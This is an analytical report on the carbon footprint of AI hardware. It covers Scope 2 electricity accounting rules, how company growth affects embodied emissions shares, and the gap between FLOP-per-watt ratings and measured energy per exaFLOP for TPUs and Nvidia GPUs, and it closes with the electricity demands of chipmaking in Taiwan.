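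### Where the electricity rules stand in late 2026

Most companies follow standards from the Greenhouse Gas (GHG) Protocol, which classes emissions from purchased electricity, heat and cooling as Scope 2. Its 2015 Scope 2 Guidance requires companies to report these emissions using both location-based and market-based methods. The GHG Protocol held a public consultation on a draft revision from October 2025 to January 2026.

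The draft would have changed both methods. For market-based accounting, large organisations would have to match their electricity use hour by hour with clean power from plants that could plausibly deliver to them. Smaller organisations could continue to match annually. Unmatched electricity would get either a fossil fuel factor or a residual factor, which leaves out clean power others have claimed. A company that bought no clean power could then report market-based emissions above its location-based ones, which would lower the manufacturing share. For location-based accounting, companies would use the most precise factor that was free, public and credible, which on some grids would be an hourly one.

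The hourly matching proposal had little support. GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026) covers nearly 1,100 responses from 56 countries and reports that opposition was strongest among companies and industry groups. Trellis' *What’s next for the GHG Protocol’s Scope 2 overhaul* reports that 22% of all respondents strongly favoured hourly matching, compared with 12% of businesses.

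The dispute is mainly about how purchases affect the grid. Many opponents argued that stricter rules would make clean power claims expensive, so companies would buy less clean power. Many supporters argued that annual matching lets companies claim power from plants that would have run anyway, and that only matching by hour and place will pay for the new plants a grid needs. Schneider and colleagues cite modelling studies that support hourly matching, even at levels below 100%. Google has a stake in the outcome. It has worked towards hourly matching since 2020, and *A smarter way to track and buy clean energy* (Stauffer, 2026) describes its expansion of certificates that record the hour of generation.

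In July 2026 the GHG Protocol's standards board asked the working group to develop several market-based approaches instead of one. Trellis reported that the group would reconvene in September to work out a compromise. By mid-November GHG Protocol had no open consultation on electricity. It expected to publish a draft of a consolidated corporate standard, which it is developing with ISO, for comment in the second quarter of 2027. The 2015 guidance therefore still applies, and companies can continue to match annually.

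The Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi), which assesses companies' climate targets, has made hourly matching optional for now under its new standard, Trellis reports. But major energy users will have to disclose how closely their consumption matches renewable generation hour by hour, according to *New climate standards could expose gaps in corporate ‘100% renewable’ tariffs* (Wright, 2026). If cloud companies publish those figures, analysts could calculate an hourly embodied share for their machines as well as the two that companies report now.

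### One year's inventory and a machine's lifetime

The electricity factor doesn't explain all the disagreement. Gupta and colleagues used annual inventories to conclude in 2021 that most of a cloud company's emissions come from construction and hardware. These sources made up half of Facebook's Scope 3 emissions in 2019.

Schneider and colleagues write that the GHG Protocol's corporate standard makes a company count all of a machine's manufacturing emissions in the year it buys the machine, instead of spreading them over the machine's life.

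If a company buys a single v5p and nothing else, its first-year inventory contains 1,101 kg of embodied emissions and 1,922 kg from electricity (location-based), so the embodied share is 36%. In each of the next five years the share is zero. Over all six years it is 9%, the same as in the life-cycle assessment, because both methods count the same emissions but assign them to different years. In practice the company would also book the building in full, which the 1,101 kg doesn't include.

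If a company bought the same number of chips every year, the difference would disappear, because the year's new chips would stand in for the wear on the old ones. A growing company buys more chips than it wears out. Suppose purchases grow continuously at a rate *g*, and that the company is now buying *P* chips a year. Each chip lasts *L* years, with embodied emissions *M* and lifetime operational emissions *O*. The chips now running are the ones bought in the last *L* years, and adding those purchases up gives:

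chips running = *P* × (1 − e^(−*gL*)) ÷ *g*

The inventory for the year then contains:

embodied emissions = *M* × *P*

operational emissions = (*O* ÷ *L*) × chips running

Dividing the first by the second gives:

embodied ÷ operational = (*M* ÷ *O*) × *gL* ÷ (1 − e^(−*gL*))

*M* ÷ *O* is the ratio in a life-cycle assessment, and the rest of the expression is a multiplier for the effect of growth. The multiplier is 1 when purchases are steady and rises with *g*. If purchases double every year, *g* is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69. With a six-year life, *gL* is 4.16 and the multiplier is about 4.2. The table applies the formula to the v5p.

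| Annual change in purchases | Multiplier | Embodied share, location-based | Embodied share, market-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Down 20% | 0.5 | 4% | 11% |
| None | 1.0 | 9% | 20% |
| Up 50% | 2.7 | 20% | 41% |
| Up 100% | 4.2 | 29% | 52% |

A company that doubles its chip purchases every year could truthfully report that more than half of its market-based emissions from v5ps came from making them, while a life-cycle assessment of the same chips put the share at 20%. The shares for doubling assume that chips arrive throughout the year, so the newest ones run for only part of it on average. Treating every chip as if it ran for the whole year in which it was bought gives lower shares of 44% and 23%.

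Purchases would have to grow almost sixfold every year for embodied emissions to reach half of the total on the location-based count, or about 1.9-fold on the market-based count. The claim that manufacturing dominates a growing company's emissions therefore usually holds only if the company also buys clean power or uses a clean grid.

The first row shows the opposite effect. When a company cuts its purchases, its older chips keep drawing power while few new ones enter the inventory, so the embodied share falls below the lifetime figure. Embodied emissions could fall from most of a company's total to a small part of it within a few years because its investment boom ended, even if its chips and electricity stayed the same.

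Useful life also matters less in a fast-growing inventory. Halving a chip's life from six years to three doubles the ratio of embodied to operational emissions when purchases are steady, but raises the ratio by only about 13% when purchases double every year.

Buildings make the effect stronger because they last longer. For a building with a twenty-year life, annual doubling gives a multiplier of about 14. Multiplying the v5p's 218 kg for the data centre by 14, and its other 884 kg by 4.2, raises its embodied share to 37% on the location-based count and 61% on the market-based one.

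Alphabet's accounts allow a rough test. The company reported about 9 million tonnes of emissions from capital goods in 2025 and 15.1 million tonnes of location-based emissions from purchased energy, a ratio of 0.59. The ratio for a v5p over its lifetime is 0.095, about a sixth as large. Google's electricity demand grew 37% that year. If its purchases and buildings grew at the same rate, the multipliers would be 2.2 for machines and 6.3 for buildings, and the formula would give a ratio of 0.29. On this estimate, growth narrows the gap from a factor of six to a factor of two.

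The rest of the gap probably has several causes. Alphabet's capital goods include storage and general-purpose servers, which have a larger embodied share than AI machines. The 37% figure is the growth in electricity use, and purchases may have grown faster if the company bought equipment before it could switch it on. The formula also assumes steady growth over many years, which no cloud company has had. Still, the test suggests that Google's reply to Gupta and colleagues is correct about the direction and explains a large part of the gap, but not all of it.

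Schneider and colleagues attribute about 32% of Google's 2023 corporate emissions to making hardware, compared with about 25% in their life-cycle assessment. The gap looks small partly because the corporate total also includes emissions unrelated to AI machines, which lowers the hardware share. According to Cruz, Google reports 18.8 million tonnes for 2025 under the GHG Protocol's rules. Capital goods made up almost half of that total. Google's headline total for that year is 14.5 million tonnes because the company now uses its own measure, which leaves out about 4.4 million.

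Emissions inventories count manufacturing in the year of purchase, so they follow capital spending closely. *Hyperscaler emissions expected to jump 60 percent in 2026* (Giles, 2026) describes an economist's method for forecasting company footprints as soon as financial data are available. Such a forecast can show a surge in emissions well before the new machines have used much electricity. Like other estimates based on spending, it can also rise because prices have risen, even if emissions have not.

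### Two training runs compared

Two assessments from 2026, one of Lucie 7B and the other of Olmo 3 by Morrison and colleagues, show how much of the disagreement comes from the grid. Olmo 3 is a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Both teams trained on H100s, so their results can be compared per GPU-hour.

The figures for Lucie below come from dividing the published yearly emissions of Jean Zay's H100 partition by the 11.39 million GPU-hours it delivers. They include refrigerant leaks and diesel under operation, so the embodied share is 42% rather than the published 46%. The figures for Olmo 3 cover only the final training runs, whereas the published 4% also includes generating training data on AMD chips, which use less power per hour.

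| Per H100 GPU-hour | Lucie 7B, France | Olmo 3, Texas |
|---|---|---|
| Grid factor (g CO2e per kWh) | 21.7 | 332 |
| Electricity (kWh) | 0.90 | 1.31 |
| Operational emissions (g CO2e) | 21 | 435 |
| Embodied emissions (g CO2e) | 15 | 13 |
| Embodied share | 42% | 3% |
| Embodied share on the other grid | 5% | 31% |

The two studies assign nearly the same embodied emissions to a GPU-hour, so almost all of the difference in their manufacturing shares comes from electricity. The emission factor for the Texan grid is 15 times that of the French grid. Neither study subtracts clean power purchases, so the gap reflects how the electricity is generated, not differences in power contracts.

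The close match in embodied emissions is partly a coincidence. Morrison and colleagues spread the hardware over four years and use a rate that implies about 456 kg per GPU if the machine runs continuously. The French assessment has a similar figure, 514 kg for the GPU and its share of the server, but spreads it over ten years, which lowers the result. It then adds storage, cooling and power equipment, which Morrison and colleagues leave out, and this raises the result again.

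Putting both studies on the same basis changes Lucie's result much more than Olmo 3's. With a four-year life for the servers and GPUs, Lucie's embodied share rises from 42% to 54%. Adding storage, cooling and power equipment to Olmo 3 at the French rates raises its share from 3% to 5%. On a grid like the one in Texas, operation dominates under almost any reasonable boundary or lifetime, but on a grid like France's, those choices determine whether manufacturing or operation is larger.

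The electricity figures also differ in quality. The French team metered the whole partition, while Morrison and colleagues measured the GPUs and used standard multipliers to account for the rest of the server and the building. This may explain some of the 45% difference in electricity per GPU-hour, though the GPUs in Texas may also have run at higher load. If the estimate from Morrison and colleagues is too high, Olmo 3's embodied share is slightly too low, but even using the French figure per GPU-hour would raise it only to about 4%.

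The totals differ much more than the rates. Training Lucie emitted about 21 tonnes CO2e, and developing Olmo 3 emitted 4,251 tonnes. Besides the grid, the main reason is how much computing each study counts. Failed runs and experiments took 82% of the H100 hours for Olmo 3, while the French assessment covers only the documented training campaign, which according to the assessment probably understates the footprint. Leaving out experiments barely changes the embodied share, though, because each GPU-hour adds to both manufacturing and operational emissions.

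## What FLOP-per-watt figures leave out

Lucie 7B and Olmo 3 both trained on H100s, so a GPU-hour meant roughly the same amount of computing in both assessments. Comparing different chips requires a measure of work, and buyers usually start with FLOP/s per watt, which is a chip's peak speed divided by its rated power. An H100 peaks at 989 trillion FLOP/s (TFLOP/s) on 16-bit numbers and is rated at up to 700 watts, which gives 1.4 TFLOP/s per watt, or 0.20 kWh per exaFLOP. Google measured its TPU v5p in use at 1.65 kWh per exaFLOP, about eight times as much. Very little of that gap has to do with which chip is better, because the H100 figure describes ideal arithmetic at full speed, while the v5p figure covers a whole machine in a data centre.

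### One chip, several ratings

A chip's peak speed depends on the number format, because narrower numbers let the same circuits do more operations per second. It also depends on sparsity, a mode in which the chip skips multiplications by zero. Sparsity doubles the peak, but only for models in which half the numbers are zeros in the right places. Nvidia's product page gives the H100's 16-bit speed as 1,979 TFLOP/s, which assumes sparsity.

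| H100 rating | Peak (TFLOP/s) | kWh per exaFLOP at 700 watts |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, no sparsity | 989 | 0.20 |
| 16-bit with sparsity, or 8-bit without | 1,979 | 0.10 |
| 8-bit with sparsity | 3,958 | 0.05 |

The spread is wider for newer chips. Nvidia's ratings for the B200 board with sparsity range from 18,000 to 144,000 TFLOP/s, depending on the format.

Real workloads get only part of the benefit of narrow formats. In *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues at Nvidia (2026) timed large matrix multiplications on the company's GB200. In theory, 4-bit numbers should have been eight times as fast as the TF32 format, but they were about 6.1 times as fast. The researchers also followed a 30-day training run on 6,144 of these GPUs that mixed 4-bit, 8-bit and 16-bit numbers. When engineers switched to only 16-bit numbers for debugging, each GPU still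 did about as many FLOPs per second. The narrow formats had raised the GPUs' rated speed but not their actual speed, presumably because the GPUs were waiting for data.

Like peak speed, rated power is an unreliable guide to how a chip runs in practice. Schneider and colleagues found that the TDP of Google's TPUs is two to six times their actual average power draw. A chip on very demanding work, however, can reach its power limit and slow down. The H100's rated 989 TFLOP/s is based on a clock speed of 1,830 megahertz. The chip could not sustain that speed when Pedersen and colleagues had it multiply large matrices continuously, the work that suits it best. Its power and temperature controls held the clock to about 1,350 megahertz on average, 74% of the maximum.

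### From peak speed to useful work

Google has published enough data on the TPU v5p to reconstruct its electricity use step by step. The chip has a peak speed of 459 TFLOP/s and draws an average of 331 watts, excluding its host server.

| Step | Change | kWh per exaFLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Peak speed and the chip's own average power | – | 0.20 |
| Achieved speed instead of peak | × 4.6 | 0.91 |
| Host server | × 1.64 | 1.50 |
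| Cooling and power losses | × 1.10 | 1.65 |
| Failed work | ÷ 0.93 | 1.77 |
| Manufacture (high estimate) | + 0.11 | 1.89 |

The last figure is about nine times the first. Achieved speed accounts for a factor of 4.6, and everything else together for a factor of about two.

The first row uses measured power. If rated power is two to six times higher, as Schneider and colleagues found across Google's TPUs, a figure calculated entirely from the data sheet would fall between 0.4 and 1.2 kWh, a range that includes the 0.91 kWh the chip alone uses. Overstated speed and overstated power partly cancel out, so a data-sheet rating can be close to the actual value by accident.

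A v5p averages about 100 TFLOP/s, or 22% of its peak. Pedersen and colleagues report that training on a group of Nvidia's large internal clusters averaged about 20% of peak over two weeks, compared with the 35% to 50% considered healthy. Figures were available for only about a fifth of the workloads. In a separate sample of 608 training jobs on H100s, the average was 25%. Jobs on 1,024 GPUs averaged 35% and jobs on 5,888 GPUs averaged 14%, though the samples are small and the models differ.

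*Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) lists the usual reasons GPUs fall short of peak as waiting for memory, communication between chips, scheduling and the structure of the program. Some of these losses come from mistakes. In one Nvidia robotics project, removing a debugging option that had been left on raised the GPUs' achieved share of peak 2.5-fold. Operators can miss such losses because the standard "GPU utilisation" reading gives the fraction of time a GPU is running any program, so a GPU stalled on a slow network can show 100%.

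The FLOP count may also be wrong. The training software for a job on 288 GPUs calculated that it was running at 54% of peak, but hardware counters measured 26%. The software had assumed that parts of the model were four times as wide as they were. Correcting this lowered its figure to 18%, so an energy-per-FLOP estimate based on the original count would have been a third of the corrected value.

### Idle power and failed work

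Google's averages cover both idle and busy hours, so the step from peak to achieved speed in the table already includes idle power. Lei, Fernandez and colleagues (2026) measured idle power separately in *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters*, recording the power of 756 GPUs in an academic cluster every second for 31 days. They found that a GPU with a program loaded draws a lot of power even when it does almost nothing. One L40S, a smaller Nvidia GPU, drew about 110 watts in that state and 35 watts with nothing loaded.

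In jobs that lasted two hours or more, loaded but inactive GPUs used 10% of the energy, and GPUs that a job had reserved but not yet loaded used another 7%. Together these raise the energy per useful FLOP by about a fifth. In long-running jobs that keep a model ready for users, loaded but inactive GPUs used 48% of the energy.

An academic cluster is a poor guide to a commercial service, so the researchers also replayed request patterns derived from OpenAI, Qwen and Azure on their own GPUs. The idle share ranged from 7% to 65%. Slowing the chips during pauses and packing requests onto fewer GPUs both saved energy but made users wait considerably longer.

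The cluster's GPUs used 41.6% of the electricity they would have used running at their rated power (TDP) the whole time, so multiplying rated power by hours would overstate their electricity use.

The v5p's 1.65 kWh also counts FLOPs that a job lost and had to repeat because a machine failed. Schneider and colleagues chose not to adjust for this. Jouppi and colleagues cite a goodput, or share of effective progress, of 93% for training Gemini 2.5 across several v5p supercomputers, compared with 97% for an earlier, smaller-scale effort on the v4. Applying 93% to everything the v5p does is a guess, since much of its work is on a smaller scale. Goodput also doesn't account for experiments that ran without a fault but led nowhere, which depend on research judgement rather than hardware.

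The table's manufacturing figure is 2,000 kWh, the high estimate for making a v5p and its share of the host, divided by the roughly 19,000 exaFLOPs the chip performs in six years.

### Comparing generations

Dividing each chip's peak speed by its average power makes Google's TPU v6e look 4.3 times as efficient as the v5p. The v6e peaks at 918 TFLOP/s and draws 153 watts on average. But in service it uses 0.86 kWh per exaFLOP against the v5p's 1.65, which makes it only 1.9 times as efficient. The v6e has twice the v5p's peak speed but averages slightly less in service, about 96 TFLOP/s.

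Google builds the v5p mainly to train large language models, and uses the v6e for a mix of training and serving that leans towards serving. At peak speed, the v5p can fetch about 6 bytes from its memory for every thousand FLOPs, and the v6e less than 2, so the v6e runs short of data sooner on work that needs a lot of memory traffic. The measured ratio fairly describes what Google got from each chip, but not what the hardware could do on the same task.

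Ironwood's rated gain in FLOP per watt depends on the number format. Jouppi and colleagues credit it with 5.6 times the v5p's peak speed per rated watt, but that figure uses Ironwood's 8-bit speed of 4,614 TFLOP/s, and the v5p runs 8-bit numbers no faster than 16-bit ones. Ironwood's 16-bit peak is 2,307 TFLOP/s, which halves the gain to 2.8 times. Measured electricity per exaFLOP fell about 3.7-fold, which is between the two rated gains.

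The measured gain in work per watt can exceed the gain in rated 16-bit FLOP per watt because an Ironwood draws only about 1.35 times as much power as a v5p, although its rated power is about 1.8 times as high. Huang and Patterson measured a fivefold rise in work per chip, which matches the ratio of the two chips' 16-bit peaks. The new chip therefore runs at about the same fraction of its peak as the old one, and the improvement comes from a higher peak at a modest increase in power.

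Jouppi and colleagues repeat a recommendation that designers judge chips by average power on completed work. They acknowledge that their own chart of progress since 2017 uses peak speed and rated power instead.

### The 88-fold gap in embodied emissions

Peak figures also distort claims about manufacturing emissions. Nvidia puts the embodied emissions of its H100 board at 0.66 grams of CO2e per exaFLOP. Google's figure for the v5p is 58 grams, or 88 times as much, and four differences account for the whole gap.

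| | Nvidia H100 | Google TPU v5p | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions counted (kg CO2e per chip) | 164 | 1,101 | 6.7 |
| Peak speed (TFLOP/s) | 1,979 | 459 | 4.3 |
| Share of peak achieved | 100% | 22% | 4.6 |
| Years of work | 4 | 6 | 0.67 |
| Grams CO2e per exaFLOP | 0.66 | 58 | 88 |

Two of the H100's entries, the 100% and the four years, are inferences, because Nvidia says only that it used 16-bit precision and the total FLOPs over the product's life. The arithmetic supports them. Nvidia's footprint for the H100 board is 1,312 kg, and eight GPUs running at 1,979 TFLOP/s for four years would perform about 2 million exaFLOPs, which gives 0.66 grams per exaFLOP. The same assumptions applied to the B200 board, with 2,274 kg and 36,000 TFLOP/s, give 0.50 grams, which matches Nvidia's published figure.

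Other assumptions fit equally well, such as five years at 80% of the sparse peak or eight years at the full peak without sparsity, but none is realistic. At the 25% of peak that Nvidia's researchers found in their 608 jobs, an H100 would need 32 years to do that much work.

The factor of 6.7 reflects both Google's wider boundary and its higher estimate for the chip itself. About half of the factor of 4.3 comes from assuming sparsity, and the rest is a real difference in speed, since the H100 is more than twice as fast as a v5p without sparsity. An H100 that ran at 25% of its ordinary 16-bit peak for six years would have embodied emissions of about 3.5 grams per exaFLOP, which is five times Nvidia's figure but still a sixteenth of Google's. The 25% covers only hours when jobs were running, so the true emissions per exaFLOP are probably somewhat higher.

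Analysts are most likely to make mistakes when they combine the two kinds of figure. For example, adding Nvidia's 0.66 grams to the v5p's measured operational figure of 605 grams (location-based) would make manufacturing look like 0.1% of the total. Manufacturing's share is 9% on Google's own consistent count.

### What one prompt uses

The choice of boundary makes a similar difference to the energy of a single answer. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* gives a narrow figure of 0.10 watt-hours for the median text prompt to the Gemini app in May 2025. This counts only active accelerators in the tenth of data centres that used the least energy per prompt, to imitate a laboratory benchmark. Averaging across the whole fleet raises the figure to 0.14 watt-hours, and adding the rest of the system raises it to 0.24.

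| Part of the system | Watt-hours per median prompt |
|---|---|
| Active accelerators | 0.14 |
| Host processors and memory | 0.06 |
| Idle machines kept in reserve | 0.02 |
| Cooling and power losses | 0.02 |
| Total | 0.24 |

The full count is 2.4 times the narrow one. Idle machines take about 10% of the total, compared with 48% in the academic serving jobs, and Google attributes the lower share to moving models between machines as demand changes. The full count leaves out training, data storage, the networks that carry the prompt and the user's own device.

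To get the median of 0.24 watt-hours per prompt, Google's researchers calculate the average energy per prompt for each model behind the app, rank the models by that average, and report the figure for the model that answered the middle prompt. They say a few long prompts and little-used models take a disproportionate share of the energy. If so, the mean over all prompts must be higher than the median, and multiplying 0.24 watt-hours by the number of prompts would probably understate the app's energy use.

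The spread is wider outside Google. The researchers note that two measurements of the same open model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, differ sixfold because of differences in method and boundaries.

### Choosing an overhead multiplier

Analysts who know only a chip's power usually multiply it by a factor to account for everything around it. Published factors range from about 1.4 to 2.5, mostly because they cover different parts of the system. Epoch AI derives its factor from Nvidia's GB200 systems running at full load. It multiplies the chips' power by 1.53 for the rest of the server, 1.14 for switches and other computing equipment, and 1.4 for cooling and losses, for a total of 2.44. The factor for cooling and losses is high because it reflects the peak load that a site must be able to supply, not a yearly average.

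| Starting point | Result | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Rated chip power (Epoch AI) | Site power at full load | 2.44 |
| Rated chip power (Epoch AI's cost model) | Average site power | 1.4 |
| Average power of a TPU v5p | Average power with host and cooling | 1.8 |
| Energy of active accelerators, Gemini prompt | All energy, including idle machines | 1.7 |

The 1.4 comes from two assumptions in Epoch AI's cost model, that equipment draws 71% of its capacity on average and that the average PUE is 1.14.

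Using the rounded factor of 2.5, Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips the major makers had sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts, close to New York State's peak demand. Epoch AI notes that this is the power needed to run every chip at full power at once. Utilities need this figure to plan connections. With the factor of 1.4, the same chips would average about 17 gigawatts, which is the figure needed to estimate a year's electricity use.

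### What the ratio is good for

FLOP/s per watt is useful when the site's power is fixed and the comparison uses one number format and one kind of work. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) used it to decide how to run GB200 chips that can draw 1,200 watts. Computation per watt was highest at about 1,000 watts, because the chips slowed only a little and the power saved could run more of them. On calculations that fetch a lot of data for each operation, the extra 200 watts made hardly any difference.

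The most efficient power setting depends on the workload, so a single rating can't capture it. *AI Application Benchmarking* (2026) found that an H100 did the most work per joule at 300 watts (43% of its rated power) when running language models and at 400 watts when training them. *The Joule Point* (2026) found a similar result for serving models, with large GPUs most efficient at 43% to 46% of rated power. It also found that one fixed setting per card suited all twenty workloads it measured, so operators wouldn't need to retune for each one.

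Few owners would choose a power cap on cost alone. According to *The Joule Point*, if a cap makes each request take 25% longer, the operator needs 25% more cards to keep up. At about $40,000 for an H100, that adds $10,000 per card, twice the cost of powering the card for five years. The cap still saves energy overall. Making the extra quarter of a card and its share of a server takes at most about 500 kWh, while an 18% cut in electricity, the low end of the savings in the paper's simulated fleet, would save about 6,000 kWh over five years. A cap adds no cost for the owner only when the chips have spare capacity. Renters have even less reason to use one because they pay by the hour, so the fastest setting is the cheapest for them even though it wastes the most energy.

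### From FLOPs to answers

Users want answers, not FLOPs, and the two are related by:

energy per answer = energy per FLOP × FLOPs per answer

A more efficient chip lowers emissions per FLOP but may raise the number of FLOPs per step. In one of the training jobs that Schneider and colleagues ran on both the TPU v5e and v6e, the v6e recorded more FLOPs per step, so emissions fell 43% per FLOP but only 27% per step. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but padding may be part of it. Chips multiply matrices in fixed-size blocks and fill the gaps with zeros, and the hardware counts the arithmetic on those zeros too. On Nvidia GPUs, Pedersen and colleagues found that padding added an average of 2% to 5% to the FLOP count for large matrices and more than 50% for some small ones. The v6e uses larger blocks than the v5e, so it may pad more.

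FLOP per watt can also understate progress. On 16-bit numbers, the B200 board's rated speed per watt is only about 1.6 times the H100 board's. But Nvidia projects that the B200 will use a tenth of the energy the H100 uses to run the language model DeepSeek-R1, because it has more memory, faster links and 4-bit arithmetic. This is a vendor's projection for a favourable case, so the real gain may be smaller, but even a fivefold gain would be about three times what the rating implies.

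Changes in the models can affect energy use more than changes in the chips. Google attributes a 23-fold reduction in energy per median prompt over the year to May 2025 to model improvements, and a 1.4-fold reduction to busier machines. Energy use for the same task also varies widely between models. *The environmental impact of ICT in the era of data* (2026) estimates that writing a five-page report takes between 9.6 and 100 watt-hours.

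Total electricity use can rise even when each answer uses less energy. Google's electricity use rose 27% in 2024 and 37% in 2025, the year it introduced Ironwood, according to Clubic's *+37%, malgré ses efforts, la consommation de électrique de Google explose* (2026).

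## Whether chipmaking can slow the growth of AI compute

Google's chip suppliers are using more electricity every year too. TSMC alone used 28.77 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billions of kWh) in 2025, according to its *2025 Sustainability Report*. That was 12.6% more than in 2024 and 59% more than in 2021. If factories ran short of electricity, memory, machines or water, they would make fewer accelerators, and AI compute would grow more slowly even if buyers had the money and the data centres.

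### How much of Taiwan's electricity goes into AI chips

TSMC's Taiwanese fabs used about 25.8 TWh of electricity in 2025, or 9% of Taiwan's consumption. This estimate is based on their 2.94 TWh of renewable electricity, which the company reports as 11.4% of their total. News reports often put TSMC's share at a tenth. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's Power Demand Hits 10% of Taiwan's Supply* (2026) gives 10.2%, but divides the company's worldwide use by Taiwan's consumption.

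Most of this went into chips for phones, cars, laptops and ordinary servers. Greenpeace's *Chipping Point* estimated that making AI chips in Taiwan used 376 GWh in 2024, about 1.5% of TSMC's electricity that year and an increase of more than 350% since 2023.

Counting wafers gives a similar answer. At the yields de Vries assumed, Nvidia's 2024 accelerators needed about 153,000 processor wafers. Making those wafers took 311 GWh, at 2,030 kWh each, and AMD's chips would account for some of the rest. TSMC shipped about 13 million wafers in 2024, counting smaller wafers by area, so Nvidia's accelerators used just over 1% of them.

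Allocating electricity by revenue gives AI chips a much larger share. TSMC told investors that AI accelerators brought in about 15% of its 2024 revenue, which would assign them 3.8 TWh, ten times Greenpeace's figure. Part of the gap is real electricity use, because TSMC's category includes Google's TPUs and other custom chips that Greenpeace left out. Much of the rest comes from the higher price of AI wafers. The wafer-based estimate is more useful for thinking about a power shortage, since cancelling an AI wafer frees only the electricity needed to process it. AI chips used a small part of Taiwan's electricity in 2024 by either estimate, about 0.1% based on wafers and 1.4% based on revenue.

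Taiwan's state-owned power company, Taipower, expects the island's chip industry to use 52 TWh of electricity in 2026, 80 TWh in 2030 and 110 TWh in 2035, as the Hong Kong news agency 香港中通社 (2026) reported in *台當局估2030年半導體產業用電佔比近25%*. Chipmakers' share of Taiwan's electricity use would rise from 17.7% to 24.3% and then 30.4%. These figures imply that chipmakers would account for about 80% of the growth in Taiwan's total electricity use from 2026 to 2030.

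The table starts from Greenpeace's 376 GWh and shows what AI chips would need in 2030 at different rates of growth.

| Yearly growth in electricity for AI chips | Use in 2030 (TWh) | Share of the 80 TWh forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 4.3 | 5% |
| 1.75-fold | 11 | 14% |
| 2-fold | 24 | 30% |
| 3-fold | 274 | 343% |

The second row is roughly the case where the computing power of new AI chips doubles every year. Making a B200 takes about 23% less electricity per unit of peak speed than making an H100, or about 12% less per year if generations are two years apart. The growth in the second row fits within Taipower's forecast. Some of the electricity would not be new demand, because TSMC can make AI chips on lines that now make phone chips.

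The electricity used to make AI chips in Taiwan could not keep tripling every year until 2030, because it would then almost equal the whole island's electricity use today. Greenpeace's estimate of this use more than tripled between 2023 and 2024. Growth in AI chip output therefore has to slow well before 2030, or much of the production has to move abroad. Other limits will probably slow growth first.

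### Whether Taiwan has enough power

Taiwan's government says its power supply is ample. *Taiwan says 2025 power supply stayed ample as demand eased* (Chuang, 2026) reports that spare generating capacity stayed above 6% throughout 2025 and above 10% on 342 days. This is good evidence about 2025, but demand fell slightly that year, and the dispute is about whether supply will stay ample when the new fabs open.

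TSMC has 19 advanced chip and packaging plants running in Taiwan and is building 13 more. Taipower's chairman, Tseng Wen-sheng, argues that companies now build fabs far faster than anyone can build power infrastructure. Some buy an existing factory and change the equipment, which is even faster. Many now ask Taipower about supply before they decide to invest. Focus Taiwan's *Taipower head wants power sector at the table in tech decisions* (2026) reports that Tseng wants the electricity industry involved in technology companies' decisions as soon as possible.

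Environmental critics worry more about where the power comes from. Chao (2026), in *TCAN Welcomes TSMC's More Ambitious Net-Zero Pathway*, estimates for the Taiwan Climate Action Network that TSMC's Taiwanese operations could use about 40 TWh by 2030. TSMC has promised to get 60% of its electricity from renewable sources by then, which is 24 TWh if applied to Taiwan alone. Its signed contracts should eventually supply about 16 TWh, so Chao finds a shortfall of 8 TWh. But the promise covers TSMC's sites worldwide, and the overseas sites already use only renewable electricity. Including their electricity use at its 2025 level reduces the shortfall to about 7 TWh.

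TSMC's energy savings offset about 22% of the growth in its electricity use in 2025. The company saved about 0.9 TWh, and its consumption rose by 3.2 TWh. Without the savings, it would have risen by 4.1 TWh. Chao calculates a higher offset of 28% by comparing the savings with the 3.2 TWh rise, which already includes their effect.

A shortage of renewable power raises each chip's embodied emissions but does not stop fabs from operating. Greenpeace reports that fossil fuels supply about 83% of Taiwan's grid electricity and that TSMC buys more than half of the renewable power on the market. *Taiwan can power its AI chip boom* (Yu, 2026) also concludes that the island has enough electricity for the boom but that not enough of it is green.

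#### Fuel, tariffs and reactors

War in the Middle East has made Taiwan's electricity more expensive to generate. Focus Taiwan's *Fuel costs estimated to increase over NT$120 billion in 2026* (2026) reports that Taipower expects to spend an extra $3.77 billion on fuel in 2026. Spread over all of Taiwan's electricity consumption, that is about 1.3 US cents per kWh, which would add less than $5 to the cost of making the silicon in a B200.

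Taiwan's electricity customers aren't paying for higher fuel costs yet. *Taiwan delays 2026 power rate decision as war drives fuel costs higher* (Liu, 2026) reports that the economy ministry postponed its decision on electricity rates in September 2026. Current rates will stay until the end of December, and the ministry is asking the state for NT$71.1 billion (about $2.2 billion) instead. Some academics object to making taxpayers bear the cost, according to Focus Taiwan's *Business groups back Taipower, CPC subsidies; scholars dissent* (2026), so rates could still rise in 2027, including for large users. TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, told shareholders that the company already pays more for power than it costs to generate and gets no subsidy, the broadcaster 三立新聞網 reported in *台積最新資料曝光 這數字太驚人！* (2026).

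Business groups also want Taiwan to restart its nuclear power plants. On 28 November 2026, about 62% of voters backed ending the nuclear phase-out, according to preliminary results in World Nuclear News' *Taiwan votes in favour of return to nuclear energy* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *Taiwan votes to reopen door to nuclear power use* reports that the last plant stopped in 2025 and could restart in about two years. Its two reactors, of just under a gigawatt each, could together generate about 15 TWh a year, roughly half of the extra electricity that Taipower expects chipmakers to need by 2030.

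#### The new law on self-generation

Taiwan's parliament passed amendments to the Energy Management Act on 21 August 2026, according to the financial news site 鉅亨網's *AI吃電大戶皮繃緊了！能管法三讀通過 新設AIDC要自備電力或儲能* (2026). Large electricity users that open or expand a site will have to install their own generators or storage. An earlier draft required both generators and storage, according to *《能源管理法》修正案三讀通過 企業能源管理邁入供電韌性新階段* (2026), a business notice carried by Taiwan's Central News Agency (中央社).

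The ministry has not yet set the size threshold or the deadlines. In July the economy minister mentioned users with contracts of 5 megawatts or more, about 700 companies, and a transition of around five years (杜, 2026, *立法委員陳亭妃籲《能源管理法》子法儘速明確 避免企業無所適從*). Before the vote, Taiwan's main industry federation asked parliament to cover only new and expanded sites and to let companies choose between alternatives, and the final law broadly does both.

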